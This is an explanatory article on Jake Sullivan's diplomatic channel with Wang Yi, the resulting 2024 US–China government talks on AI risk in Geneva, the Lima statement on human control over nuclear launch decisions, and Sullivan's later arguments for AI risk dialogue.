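# Jake Sullivan's channel with Wang Yi and the launch of US–China talks on AI risk

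## How AI entered the Sullivan–Wang talks, from Vienna to Bangkok

Between May 2023 and August 2024 Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to US President Joe Biden, held four long private meetings with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. They met in Vienna, Malta, Bangkok and Beijing, and both governments call the series a strategic channel. The agenda began with Taiwan, Russia's war in Ukraine and the general state of relations, and AI was added late. Sullivan and Wang used the channel to prepare the summit of 15 November 2023 at Woodside, California, where Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to open government talks on AI. They then used it to settle when those talks would start, and the first session took place in Geneva in May 2024.

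The meetings were private, so outsiders know about them from readouts (the summaries each government publishes after a diplomatic meeting), briefings that unnamed American officials gave to reporters, and what Sullivan said later. These accounts sometimes differ on when AI came up and what the two sides thought they had agreed.

### Why the two governments wanted a private channel

Before Wang, Sullivan used the channel with Yang Jiechi, Wang's predecessor as director of the Chinese Communist Party's central foreign affairs office, a post that outranks the foreign minister. Sullivan and Yang last met in Luxembourg in June 2022. Wang, a member of the party's Politburo, held only the party post when he met Sullivan in Vienna. In July 2023, Xi abruptly removed the foreign minister, Qin Gang, and Wang returned as foreign minister, NBC DFW reported. Wang therefore ran both the party office and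 the ministry from the Malta meeting onwards.

By early 2023 there was little other high-level contact. Beijing had cut military communications in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the country, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken cancelled a trip to Beijing. Axios' *Sullivan meets with China's top diplomat as U.S. seeks to reopen communication* (2023) described communication between the capitals as largely severed after that. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials Previewing the President’s Upcoming Bilateral* (2023), an American official said Washington had struggled to reach anyone important in Beijing during the balloon crisis.

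In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on National Security Advisor* (2023), held the day after the Vienna meeting, an official said both sides valued a "low-profile channel" for the more complex issues and often found it easier to meet in a third country. The official denied that Washington had made concessions to get the meeting or that either side had set conditions. The two days of talks gave Sullivan and Wang time to explain their positions at length, though the official did not expect either to change the other's mind.

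### Vienna and Malta

Sullivan and Wang first met in this channel on 10 and 11 May 2023, in Vienna, without announcing it beforehand. They met for more than eight hours, but consecutive interpretation, in which each speaker stops for the translator, took up about half of that time. At a public Council on Foreign Relations event, *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*, on 30 January 2024, Sullivan said the aim in Vienna was to restore some normality. He said the two men left with a rough plan of high-level visits, which both sides hoped would lead to a Biden–Xi meeting in San Francisco in November 2023, when the city would host the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

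The public record of the Vienna meeting does not mention AI. The White House readout listed bilateral issues, regional and global security, Ukraine and Taiwan, "among other topics". The official who briefed reporters gave counternarcotics as an example of a problem the two countries might work on together. The phrase "among other topics" leaves open the possibility that AI came up in passing, but there is no evidence that it did.

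The same official was pleased with Beijing's statement and read it as accepting the need to "stabilize and manage competition". The English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Holds a Meeting with Assistant to the US President* (2023), mentions stabilising but not competition. Managed competition was Sullivan's own formula for the relationship, which Beijing had not adopted in May 2023. It meant competing hard while using diplomacy to keep the rivalry from becoming a conflict.

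Over the summer, Blinken, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, climate envoy John Kerry and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo all travelled to China. Critics called the visits one-sided. Sullivan replied in January that they were meant to lead to visits in both directions, and that Chinese officials had started coming to Washington in the autumn.

On 16 and 17 September Sullivan and Wang met again, in Malta, for about 12 hours. They mainly discussed the coming meeting between the presidents. Neither government's published account mentions AI. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan’s Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2023) lists much the same subjects as the Vienna readout. *Senior Chinese official Wang Yi meets US Sullivan* (2023), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, covers Taiwan, a programme of consultations and China's right to develop.

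According to Reuters' *Biden top aide held hours of 'constructive' talks with Chinese diplomat* (2023), a US official said Washington had told China it was ready to work together on counternarcotics, AI and climate change. AP's *Biden’s national security adviser holds two days of talks in Malta* also lists AI among the subjects Sullivan and Wang discussed. Both agencies drew on a briefing by a senior administration official, so their reports probably count as one source.

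Sullivan's account from the following January is slightly different. He said that in Malta he and Wang had laid out what they hoped to accomplish "on issues like counternarcotics and mil-mil channels", meaning contacts between the two militaries. He did not mention AI, so it was evidently not what he remembered first about Malta, but "like" marks the two issues as examples, so the accounts are compatible.

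AI seems to have entered the channel in Malta as an American offer, one item among several. Wang's answer is not on record. This was not the first American approach to China on the subject. In November 2023, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, told the news site Semafor he had heard that the United States had proposed talks on military AI at different points and "had gotten burned". By his account, American diplomats felt that the Chinese side was not engaging seriously.

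### Chips in the background

In Malta, Wang told Sullivan that nobody could stop China's development or take away the Chinese people's right to it. Xinhua's short report does not explain what prompted the remark. Wang very likely had American export controls in mind, since Xi used almost the same language about them two months later.

These controls limit the sale to China of advanced computer chips and the equipment for making them. The Biden administration introduced them in October 2022 and updated them in October 2023, between the Malta meeting and the summit. Developers train the most capable AI models on large numbers of such chips, so the controls directly affect China's AI industry. Sullivan defended them on military grounds, as tailored measures to stop American technology from undermining the security of the United States and its allies. The administration's slogan was "small yard,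 high fence", meaning strict protection for a narrow band of technologies. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan credited the first Trump administration with starting the technology restrictions, which his own team then "built out into a full strategy".

Sullivan did not treat the controls as something to trade for better relations. He told his audience in January 2024 that American officials had used the past year's meetings to explain the measures and warn Beijing where they were heading, and that more updates would come as the technology advanced. Stephen Hadley, a former national security adviser who chaired the event, pressed him on whether Washington should admit that measures taken for its own security would also hurt the Chinese economy. Sullivan did not quite answer, but said the administration had become much more direct about what it was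 doing and why, and that China had for years taken measures in the name of national security that harmed American workers and firms.

### One agreement, two wordings

Wang came to Washington at the end of October for two days of meetings with Blinken and Sullivan. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan’s Meeting with People’s Republic* (2023) did not list AI among the topics. (This shorter meeting explains why American officials later counted Bangkok as the fourth meeting with Wang, while Sullivan called it his third "extended round".) On 9 November, six days before the summit, a Reuters reporter asked whether fentanyl, AI and Americans detained in China would come up, and an administration official would say only that it was "possible" that all three would.

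The press expected more than that. The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) came closer the day before the summit, predicting a formal channel for discussion. Its sources had not yet heard whether the talks would be "track 1", between governments only, or "track 1.5", which includes outside experts as well as officials. Semafor also quoted the newsletter writer Bill Bishop, who warned that Beijing wanted a working group on AI "to complain about tech controls".

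At Woodside the presidents agreed to hold government-to-government talks on AI, but they did not announce a ban. Each side described the agreement in its own words. The American version is in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). China released three texts within about a day: the official account of the summit, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023); a list of results that Wang gave to the press, the ministry's *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes Reached* (2023); and a two-sentence news item, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).

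| Text | Wording on AI | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| White House, summit readout | The leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety, through government talks | A paragraph of its own, after drugs and military contacts |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summit account | The presidents agreed to promote "dialogue and cooperation" in various areas, including "China-U.S. government talks on AI" | In one sentence with the counternarcotics working group |
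| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang's list of results | The two heads of state "agreed to establish government talks on artificial intelligence" | Under "global governance", after climate change |
| Xinhua, news item | Xi and Biden agreed to establish government talks on AI | The whole of the item |

The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI systems. At his press conference, Biden said experts from both countries would discuss "risk and safety issues". The three Chinese texts announce the talks but don't specify what they will cover, and none uses the word "risk" or "safety" in connection with AI.

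In the Chinese account, Xi named AI and climate change as emerging areas where the two countries had common interests, and called for cooperation on AI, drugs, law enforcement, and science and technology. The ministry also reported that Biden was ready to strengthen cooperation on AI. In the same account, Xi complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests", and called the stifling of China's technological progress a form of containment.

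The Chinese wording may be strategic, as Bishop's warning suggests, but the wording alone does not prove it. Talks about risk would leave chips off the agenda, whereas in talks about AI cooperation in general, a Chinese delegate could reasonably ask why the United States refuses to sell the hardware. However, Chinese summaries of summits tend to describe everything as cooperation, and the same sentence described the counternarcotics working group that way, though nobody disputed its purpose. The Chinese account also says the two presidents stressed the importance of "responsibly managing competitive aspects of the relationship", which is close to the idea missing from Beijing's Vienna statement in May, so Beijing was not simply avoiding American vocabulary.

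Sheehan compared the two versions the next day in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, a commentary with two Carnegie colleagues (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan 2023). It called the result on AI modest, described the Chinese statement as vaguer than the American one, and noted that the form and substance of the talks were unclear. Nobody outside knew who would speak for China. The Cyberspace Administration of China writes the country's AI rules and was the lead author of the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi had announced that autumn. Yet the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the Chinese delegation to Britain's AI Safety Summit at the start of November. The two bodies have different skills and concerns, so the choice between them would shape what the talks could cover. Sheehan advised the two countries to start by learning how each regulates AI at home and to leave binding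 agreements for later.

Military uses were another gap. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) noted that neither Biden's remarks nor the White House readout tied AI to nuclear weapons, though several experts had told the outlet that a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command was the easiest thing for the two countries to agree on. Agreement may have been harder than it looked, since the United States had just dropped a passage on human control of nuclear weapons from its own non-binding declaration on military AI, fearing that the passage would deter other states from endorsing the declaration. Some 45 countries had joined by then, but China had not.

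### Bangkok

Sullivan and Wang met in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024 to follow up on the Woodside summit. The White House said they met for about 12 hours. Mark Magnier reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Sullivan said nine. Meals and breaks may explain the difference.

By then the two governments had made uneven progress on the summit's three main agreements. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had spoken with his Chinese counterpart on 21 December, and defence officials had held policy talks in early January. The counternarcotics working group was to meet in Beijing on 30 January, and China had already warned its chemical industry about trafficking in fentanyl ingredients. The two governments had not met on AI or set a date to do so.

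Both governments' accounts of the Bangkok meeting give spring as the time for talks on AI. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan’s Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* refers to "next steps towards holding a U.S.-China dialogue on AI in the spring". This time the Chinese account is more definite. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Holds Meetings with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024), the two sides agreed to hold the first meeting of an "inter-governmental dialogue mechanism" on AI that spring. This wording suggests a series of meetings, although neither government publicly committed to a second.

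Only the American account suggested that the two sides had moved closer since Woodside on what the AI talks would cover. In the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan’s Meeting with Foreign Minister Wang* (2024), an official said both sides had reiterated their interest in discussing "safety and risks posed by advanced forms of AI". The Chinese readout again gives the dialogue no subject beyond AI itself. It records Wang's objection to "overstretching" the concept of security to hold back other countries, and an agreement to keep discussing where national security ends and ordinary economic activity begins. Sullivan confirmed that he and Wang had discussed that boundary without agreeing on it. The argument over chips therefore continued during the same two days as the planning for the AI talks, but as a separate item.

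Three days after the Bangkok meeting, Sullivan told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the main next step was to "fix the launch of this AI dialogue", which would begin in the spring. He said he and Wang had "talked through what the elements of that would look like", but he did not list them. When Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised the difference between open and closed systems of government, Sullivan agreed that the United States and China had very different visions of how to govern AI, and said this was why their dialogue would be limited to managing risk. His answer is the clearest statement from these months of how narrow the American side meant the talks to be, and there is no comparable Chinese statement.

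American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, in the spring as planned. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) presented the meeting as a follow-up to Woodside. Sullivan and Wang discussed AI again in Beijing that August.

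## Geneva, Beijing and Lima: what the 2024 talks produced

The Geneva talks ended without an agreement. Both governments said they wanted a second round, but none took place while Biden was president. The year's only joint commitment on AI safety came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan had publicly proposed this in June 2023, three months before the first report that he and Wang had discussed AI.

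### Seven hours in Geneva

Blinken and Wang agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the first formal talks (Martina and Hunnicutt, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, Reuters). The White House named Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy on Sullivan's National Security Council staff, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, to lead the American delegation. Officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, went with them.

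Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China. The ministry's account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, says the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning agency, the Cyberspace Administration and the party foreign affairs office that Wang directs also took part. After Woodside, Sheehan had wondered whether the Cyberspace Administration or the science ministry would represent China. Both attended, but the chairman was a diplomat responsible for relations with Washington. That may mean Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of US–China relations, though it is weak evidence because one of the American leaders also came from the State Department. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

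The two delegations, of roughly nine officials each, talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) noted in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that the officials were mid-level.

American officials had set modest aims. In a call with reporters the Friday before, one said the talks would not focus on "any particular deliverables". The delegations would exchange views on the technical risks of AI, especially of advanced systems, and each side could state its concerns directly. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* quotes the same official on the limits of what the United States would discuss. Washington would not cooperate with Beijing on frontier research "in any matter", and its "technology protection policies" were "not up for negotiation". Those policies included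 the chip controls, which Chinese officials had been raising in nearly every meeting.

The US official told Reuters and others that China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the safety of the United States and its allies. NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that officials said they would repeat those concerns in Geneva. When a reporter asked whether nuclear weapons would have priority, the official expected a discussion of the "full range of risks" but would not elaborate.

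### What each government said afterwards

Each government published its own account the day after the meeting, and there was no joint statement. Both called the discussion constructive. The White House said that the United States had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, noted that the spokesperson did not explain what sort of misuse she meant or who else was responsible. Their AP report also described China's digital surveillance system, which is one obvious candidate for the misuse.

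The Chinese government protested against American "restrictions and repression" in AI, making clear its "solemn position", according to the English version of CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Geopolitechs translated the same passage as a "stern stance" on "restrictions and pressure". Neither government reported the other's complaint.

The Chinese account does not name the restrictions, but RSIS had no doubt that they were the Commerce Department's export controls. Beijing had other grievances. Biden had signed an order in August 2023 limiting American investment in China's AI industry, and Reuters had reported shortly before the talks that his administration planned to keep China and Russia away from the proprietary models behind popular chatbots.

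China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports, without giving a source, that the Chinese delegates tried to get the technology limits reversed and suggested joint research and development projects. If they did suggest joint projects, they were asking for something that American officials had publicly ruled out a few days earlier.

The two sides also differed over where countries should agree on rules for AI. China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, which AP observed could sideline the United States. China-US Focus saw China's position partly as a way to stop American companies or the US government from dominating the rules, and partly as an appeal to developing countries. The White House spoke more generally of building "global consensus" around safe, secure and trustworthy systems.

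The Chinese position had changed on one point since Woodside, when Beijing announced the talks without mentioning risk. After Geneva, Beijing said the delegations had exchanged views on "the risks of AI, global governance and other issues of concern", and that both sides recognised risks as well as opportunities. Beijing had accepted AI risk, the American subject for the talks, but only as one of several topics.

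### What participants remembered

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a *Los Angeles Times* article, gave a less favorable account of the meeting two years later. Four attendees told the newspaper that the Americans had arrived with high hopes and quickly lost them. The Chinese delegates treated worries about runaway AI as "almost theoretical" and soon turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing regarded as another American attempt to hold China back.

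The newspaper did not give the four people's names or nationalities, but it told the story from the American side. The only participant it named was Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, and it included no Chinese delegate's account. The high hopes are a little surprising after a press call in which officials promised almost nothing. Officials may have been managing expectations, as governments usually do before a first meeting. Or they may have hoped for a serious conversation about risk rather than an agreement, in which case the two accounts don't conflict.

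The Japan Times reported on 23 May 2024 that officials from both sides had stressed a shared desire to prevent nightmares such as a nuclear war started by a computer. Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its published account. The newspaper's report is harder to reconcile with the recollections, but both could be right, since a Chinese official could take accidental nuclear war seriously and still think it far-fetched that an AI system would escape its makers' control. The agreement that the two countries reached six months later fits this reading, because it dealt with nuclear weapons and did not address runaway AI.

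Sullivan gave the *Los Angeles Times* much the same explanation of the Chinese attitude. He said the Chinese were less "AGI-pilled" than the Americans, meaning less convinced that they should plan for artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual work a person can. They therefore found American talk of misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims other than those its makers intended) and loss of control "a bit abstract". He also said that they "naturally" regard an American proposal to limit some capability as "a trap". Remler, however, doubted that Beijing was really uninterested in general intelligence or unaware of its dangers, because Chinese engineers follow American AI closely. If he is right, some of the indifference in Geneva was a bargaining position.

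Sullivan judged Geneva less harshly than the four participants did. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, which Project Syndicate first published in 2025, Sullivan (2026) conceded that the session had not produced "any significant results". He thought it important that the session had happened at all, and said the two sides had identified "critical areas of risk" that needed more work. Neither he nor the two governments named those areas, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Sullivan had also helped set up the talks and was arguing for new ones, so he was hardly a neutral witness.

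Other assessments are less generous. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, called the outcomes "modest". Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, introduced an article on the prospects for new talks by saying that earlier dialogues had "ended in failure". The assessments differ partly because people expect different things from a first meeting. American officials had asked only for an exchange of views and got one, but such an exchange is useful mainly as preparation for a second meeting.

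### Fourteen hours in Beijing

Sullivan tried to arrange that second meeting in late August, on his first visit to China as national security adviser. He and Wang held their fourth long session on 27 and 28 August, outside Beijing. He also met Xi and General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. According to a White House transcript, Sullivan told reporters at the end of the trip that the meetings had totalled 14 hours and that no American official had met the commission's vice chairman in eight years.

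AI was on the agenda as one of the Woodside commitments, alongside drugs and military contacts. Sullivan said they had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks". Beijing said the second round would take place "at an appropriate time", as Lim (2024) reported in *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation* for Singapore's *Straits Times*. Lim reasonably took the two statements together as an agreement to hold a second round. Neither government named a month or season, although both had named spring for the first round when they met in Bangkok seven months earlier.

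Other subjects mattered more. When a Chinese reporter asked Sullivan what he hoped to achieve before the administration ended in January, he mentioned stability in the relationship, progress on drugs, deeper military contacts and "other issues as well", but not AI. The most concrete result of the visit was a planned telephone call between the two countries' regional military commanders. Sullivan said he and General Zhang had exchanged views on Taiwan, the South China Sea and cyber issues, but he did not mention AI in weapons.

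The dispute over technology continued unchanged. Wang told Sullivan that the United States should "stop suppressing China" in trade and technology. Sullivan described a "vigorous give-and-take" on economics and national security, in which he defended the restrictions and the Chinese repeated in private what they had said in public.

The second round did not happen before Biden left office. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the United States should jointly advance AI safety", 2026) that the two countries held no formal dialogue on AI in the two years after their last official one, in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* likewise counts Geneva as the only precedent for the talks the two governments were preparing in 2026.

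None of these sources explains why, but a likely reason is that the American election was only ten weeks away when Sullivan left Beijing. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told Lim at the time that a president could deliver little in his last few months and that Beijing probably knew it. He saw the planned AI and military talks as "some forward movement", but thought either side could easily reverse it.

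### From a speech to a sentence in Lima

The Lima statement has a longer history than the Geneva talks. On 2 June 2023, three weeks after the Vienna meeting, Sullivan gave a speech on nuclear strategy to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons (Sullivan 2023, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*). He proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) start by notifying one another of missile launches and then move on to harder measures. The first of these was keeping a "human-in-the-loop" for the "command, control, and employment of nuclear weapons", meaning that a person has to take or approve a step before the system can go ahead.

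The United States had already adopted this rule for itself. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop at every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association claims some of the credit because it had pressed for the principle with a national AI commission whose report influenced the review.

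The case for the rule is that AI, while it can help detect an incoming attack, can also speed up decisions until there is little time to question a warning. In its report of the speech, the Deccan Herald explained that a president might learn too late that the warning came from bad data or a faulty sensor. Some governments may still find automation attractive, because computers could retaliate even after a first strike had killed a country's leaders.

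Sullivan did not expect China to agree quickly. In the speech he complained that Beijing would not share the size of its nuclear forces or give notice of launches, and that it had shown no willingness to "compartmentalize", or discuss nuclear dangers separately from its other disputes with Washington. Almost a year later the State Department was still pressing China and Russia to match the American commitment. At the press conference in Lima, a reporter pointed out that China had refused that autumn to sign a Seoul conference document that kept AI out of nuclear launches.

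In his later essay, Sullivan wrote that the statement took "more than a year of negotiation", so talks about it must have begun around the time of the Woodside summit or earlier. That would explain press reports that the presidents would announce something similar there. Sullivan does not say who negotiated it. He and Wang probably handled at least part of it, since they prepared the presidents' meetings, but neither government's published account of Geneva mentions nuclear weapons, and the White House readout of the August session does not connect nuclear weapons with AI.

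He gave two reasons for the delay. China was suspicious of any American proposal to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing to it with Washington would "open daylight" between Beijing and its closest major partner, Moscow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* attributes part of this suspicion to China never having gone through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened American and Soviet leaders into their first agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing within nine months.

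Beijing eventually agreed. When reporters in Lima asked what had changed, Sullivan would not speculate about Chinese motives. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," he said, according to the White House transcript. Xi complained about export controls at the same meeting and Biden refused to loosen them, so China does not seem to have made its agreement conditional on relief from the chip controls. This counts against the idea that Beijing would discuss AI only to attack the controls. But the pledge required China to give up very little. Sullivan said he did not believe there was an "imminent risk" of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

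### What the statement covers

According to the White House readout, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported the next day that an official Chinese summary made the same point. The readout's sentence does not mention artificial intelligence, but it appears in a paragraph about AI, and Sullivan told reporters that it concerned "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine".

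The sentences around it are softer. In the sentence before it, the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems, improve safety and international cooperation, and promote "AI for good for all". The first part is American language from Woodside, while "AI for good" echoes the Chinese account of Geneva. In the sentence after it, the leaders called for developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", without saying what that would rule out.

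The nuclear commitment in the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan's original proposal in 2023 was broader, referring to command, control and employment, and the American policy of 2022 also covers actions that inform the president's decision. Under the Lima wording, either country could let AI sift the warning data, judge whether an attack was under way and recommend a response, as long as a human gave the order. A president could therefore still act on a false warning. Some later summaries overstate the commitment. The *Los Angeles Times*, for example, wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear "command and control".

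The statement also leaves "human control" undefined, so it is unclear whether a commander with thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would meet the standard. It does not provide for inspections or exchanges of information, and it creates no body to which either side could bring a complaint. China-US Focus had warned in June that parallel statements by the two governments would be hard to verify and enforce, and this one has that weakness. Fixing it would be hard because a country would have to open some of its most secret systems to inspection to show that no software could launch a weapon.

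Sullivan valued the statement mainly as a precedent. He told reporters in Lima that "you need to start somewhere", and that the greater long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. In 2026 he called the statement "a breaking of the seal". This is a reasonable argument for a first step, but it depends on further steps following. Sullivan was careful not to predict any, and said it would be up to China whether to go further. It would also be up to Donald Trump, who had won the presidential election eleven days before the meeting. When a reporter asked whether there was any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not."

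## Sullivan's case for discussing AI risk with China

Sullivan made most of his case for AI talks with China after he left office in January 2025. As national security adviser, he usually defended the talks in a few sentences within speeches about keeping America's lead. Since leaving, he has argued for them at length in three essays, several interviews and an October 2026 forum at Harvard, where he now teaches.

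Sullivan argues that neither country will win the technological rivalry outright, so each has to live with the other. He also argues that AI creates dangers for both, and that racing makes several of them worse. He concludes that the two countries with the most advanced AI have to discuss those dangers directly while they go on competing.

### What he said in office

Sullivan's case starts with its oldest argument, that Washington should stop trying to transform China and seek "favorable terms of coexistence". He and Kurt Campbell, later a colleague in the Biden administration, made it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019, and Sullivan repeated it at the Council on Foreign Relations in January 2024. He said then that decades of efforts to change China had failed, and that the competition would not lead to "a neat and decisive end state". AI was a small part of that speech. He listed its risks with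 climate change, health security and global economic stability as subjects on which Washington was ready to coordinate.

The same speech helps explain why he limited the dialogue to risk. He wanted a few working-level consultations on chosen subjects, like the one on drugs, rather than "dialogue just for dialogue's sake". Agreeing on shared rules for governing AI would have been much harder, because the two governments disagree about what AI should be allowed to do to citizens. Sullivan said the American approach rested on protecting fundamental rights, and he pursued rules through other channels, including a Council of Europe treaty and the UN General Assembly. Talks about risk need less common ground, because governments that disagree about censorship can still both want to prevent a bioweapon attack.

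Sullivan (2024) returned to the subject in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, a speech on 24 October 2024 presenting the administration's first national security strategy for AI. He said the United States "should always be willing to engage in dialogue" with China about AI, to understand risks and correct misperceptions. He immediately added that the talks did not lessen American concern about China's use of AI for repression and misinformation. Most of the speech urged the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster than their rivals.

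Sullivan sounded more alarmed in a telephone interview three days before leaving office, reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He warned that failure to manage AI could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative", and could put extremely lethal weapons in many more hands. As the reporters paraphrased him, he thought Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI, as earlier leaders had done for nuclear weapons. He also said, "I personally am not an AI doomer."

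### Four dangers

Sullivan gave his fullest list of the dangers in a Project Syndicate essay in late 2025. The first is an attack by terrorists or other non-state groups. AI could help them paralyse critical infrastructure through cyberattacks, or make new bioweapons that evade detection or treatment. He also mentions disinformation campaigns and lethal drones that strike almost without warning. The danger grows as AI improves and spreads, and both countries are working hard to improve their models and distribute them around the world. An attacker could use a Chinese model against the United States or an American one against China, so neither government can protect its people with its own rules alone. Axios compared the problem to climate change, where America could do everything right and still suffer if China did not.

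Military AI poses a different danger because it shortens the time for decisions, as the nuclear case shows, and could start or escalate a conflict that nobody wanted. Competition adds to the pressure, since a military that keeps slower checks may fear losing to one that has dropped them.

Sullivan says in a single sentence that as banks come to depend on AI, automated trading could cause a market crash unless there is enough "firewalling", meaning barriers that stop a failure from spreading. He doesn't describe how the crash would happen, but the usual worry is that many programs react to the same signal by selling, and each wave of sales sets off another.

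The fourth danger is misalignment, which Sullivan places further in the future. He says a powerful misaligned system could threaten "grievous harm to humanity".

His emphasis on this last danger has changed. In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* (2025), an August interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he sorted AI's effects into security, economics, society and existential questions. He called the existential ones "too imponderable at the moment" and said he was concentrating on the rest. When the host, Nathan Labenz, said he worried more about them, Sullivan answered that he took them seriously but felt less equipped to solve them. He thought work on nearer problems, such as cyberattacks, would prepare governments for the harder ones.

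By the spring of 2026, Sullivan was giving much more emphasis to loss of control. In *The Tech High Ground*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sullivan (2026) warned that competition without regard for risk "could lead to dangerous proliferation or loss of control". He made cooperation with China one of the four main parts of his technology strategy and called it "a core pillar of the approach, not an afterthought". Cooperation had seemed much less central in his speeches as national security adviser.

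### Why experts and companies cannot do it alone

Sullivan wants Track 2 talks between experts, companies and former officials to continue. He told The Wire China in March 2026 that they help each side understand the other's concerns, and that this understanding filters up to governments. He thought engineers from both countries might also invent useful safety measures together, because private companies develop so much of the technology. He had not yet joined a Track 2 dialogue on AI but intended to.

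He was less sure that such meetings could settle particular disputes, and he said further progress would ultimately need statements and agreements from Trump and Xi. A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, like the one in the Lima statement, has to come from the governments that own the weapons, though experts can recommend it.

Sullivan also wants governments to start talking before they know exactly what they need to agree on, because negotiations are slow and AI can change a great deal in a year. He said the Lima sentence was "the lowest of low hanging fruit" and still took a year to negotiate. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S*, an interview broadcast on 9 February 2026, he said AI risk should be near the top of the agenda when Trump and Xi met that year.

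### What nuclear arms control can and cannot teach

Sullivan often compares AI talks with nuclear arms control. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had in mind "a modern version of arms control", and he told PBS that talks with China would be "as serious, as technical, as sustained" as those of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits while both were building weapons, and he takes this as evidence that rivals can manage a shared danger without first becoming friends.

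Sullivan does not think the old methods will transfer easily to AI, and he gives five reasons in the Project Syndicate essay. The first is that verification is harder. Missiles and warheads have "detectable signatures", but discovering everything an algorithm can do is very hard.

If two countries each promise to deploy no more than 1,000 missiles, satellites can photograph many of the silos, launchers and submarines those missiles need. Inspectors can visit a base, count what is there and compare the total with the other government's declaration. The count stays roughly right for a while because building missiles is slow.

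Suppose the same countries promise not to release any AI model that could help someone make a bioweapon. A model is a large file of numbers. Its owner can copy it quickly, and nobody can tell what it can do just by looking at the file. Inspectors would have to run it and ask it questions. They could confirm that a model was dangerous if it gave dangerous help, but they couldn't rule it out otherwise, because they might have asked the wrong questions or the developer might add the ability later with further training. Inspectors could instead count the chips in a data centre, but this would show only how much computing power a country had, not what it had built with it.

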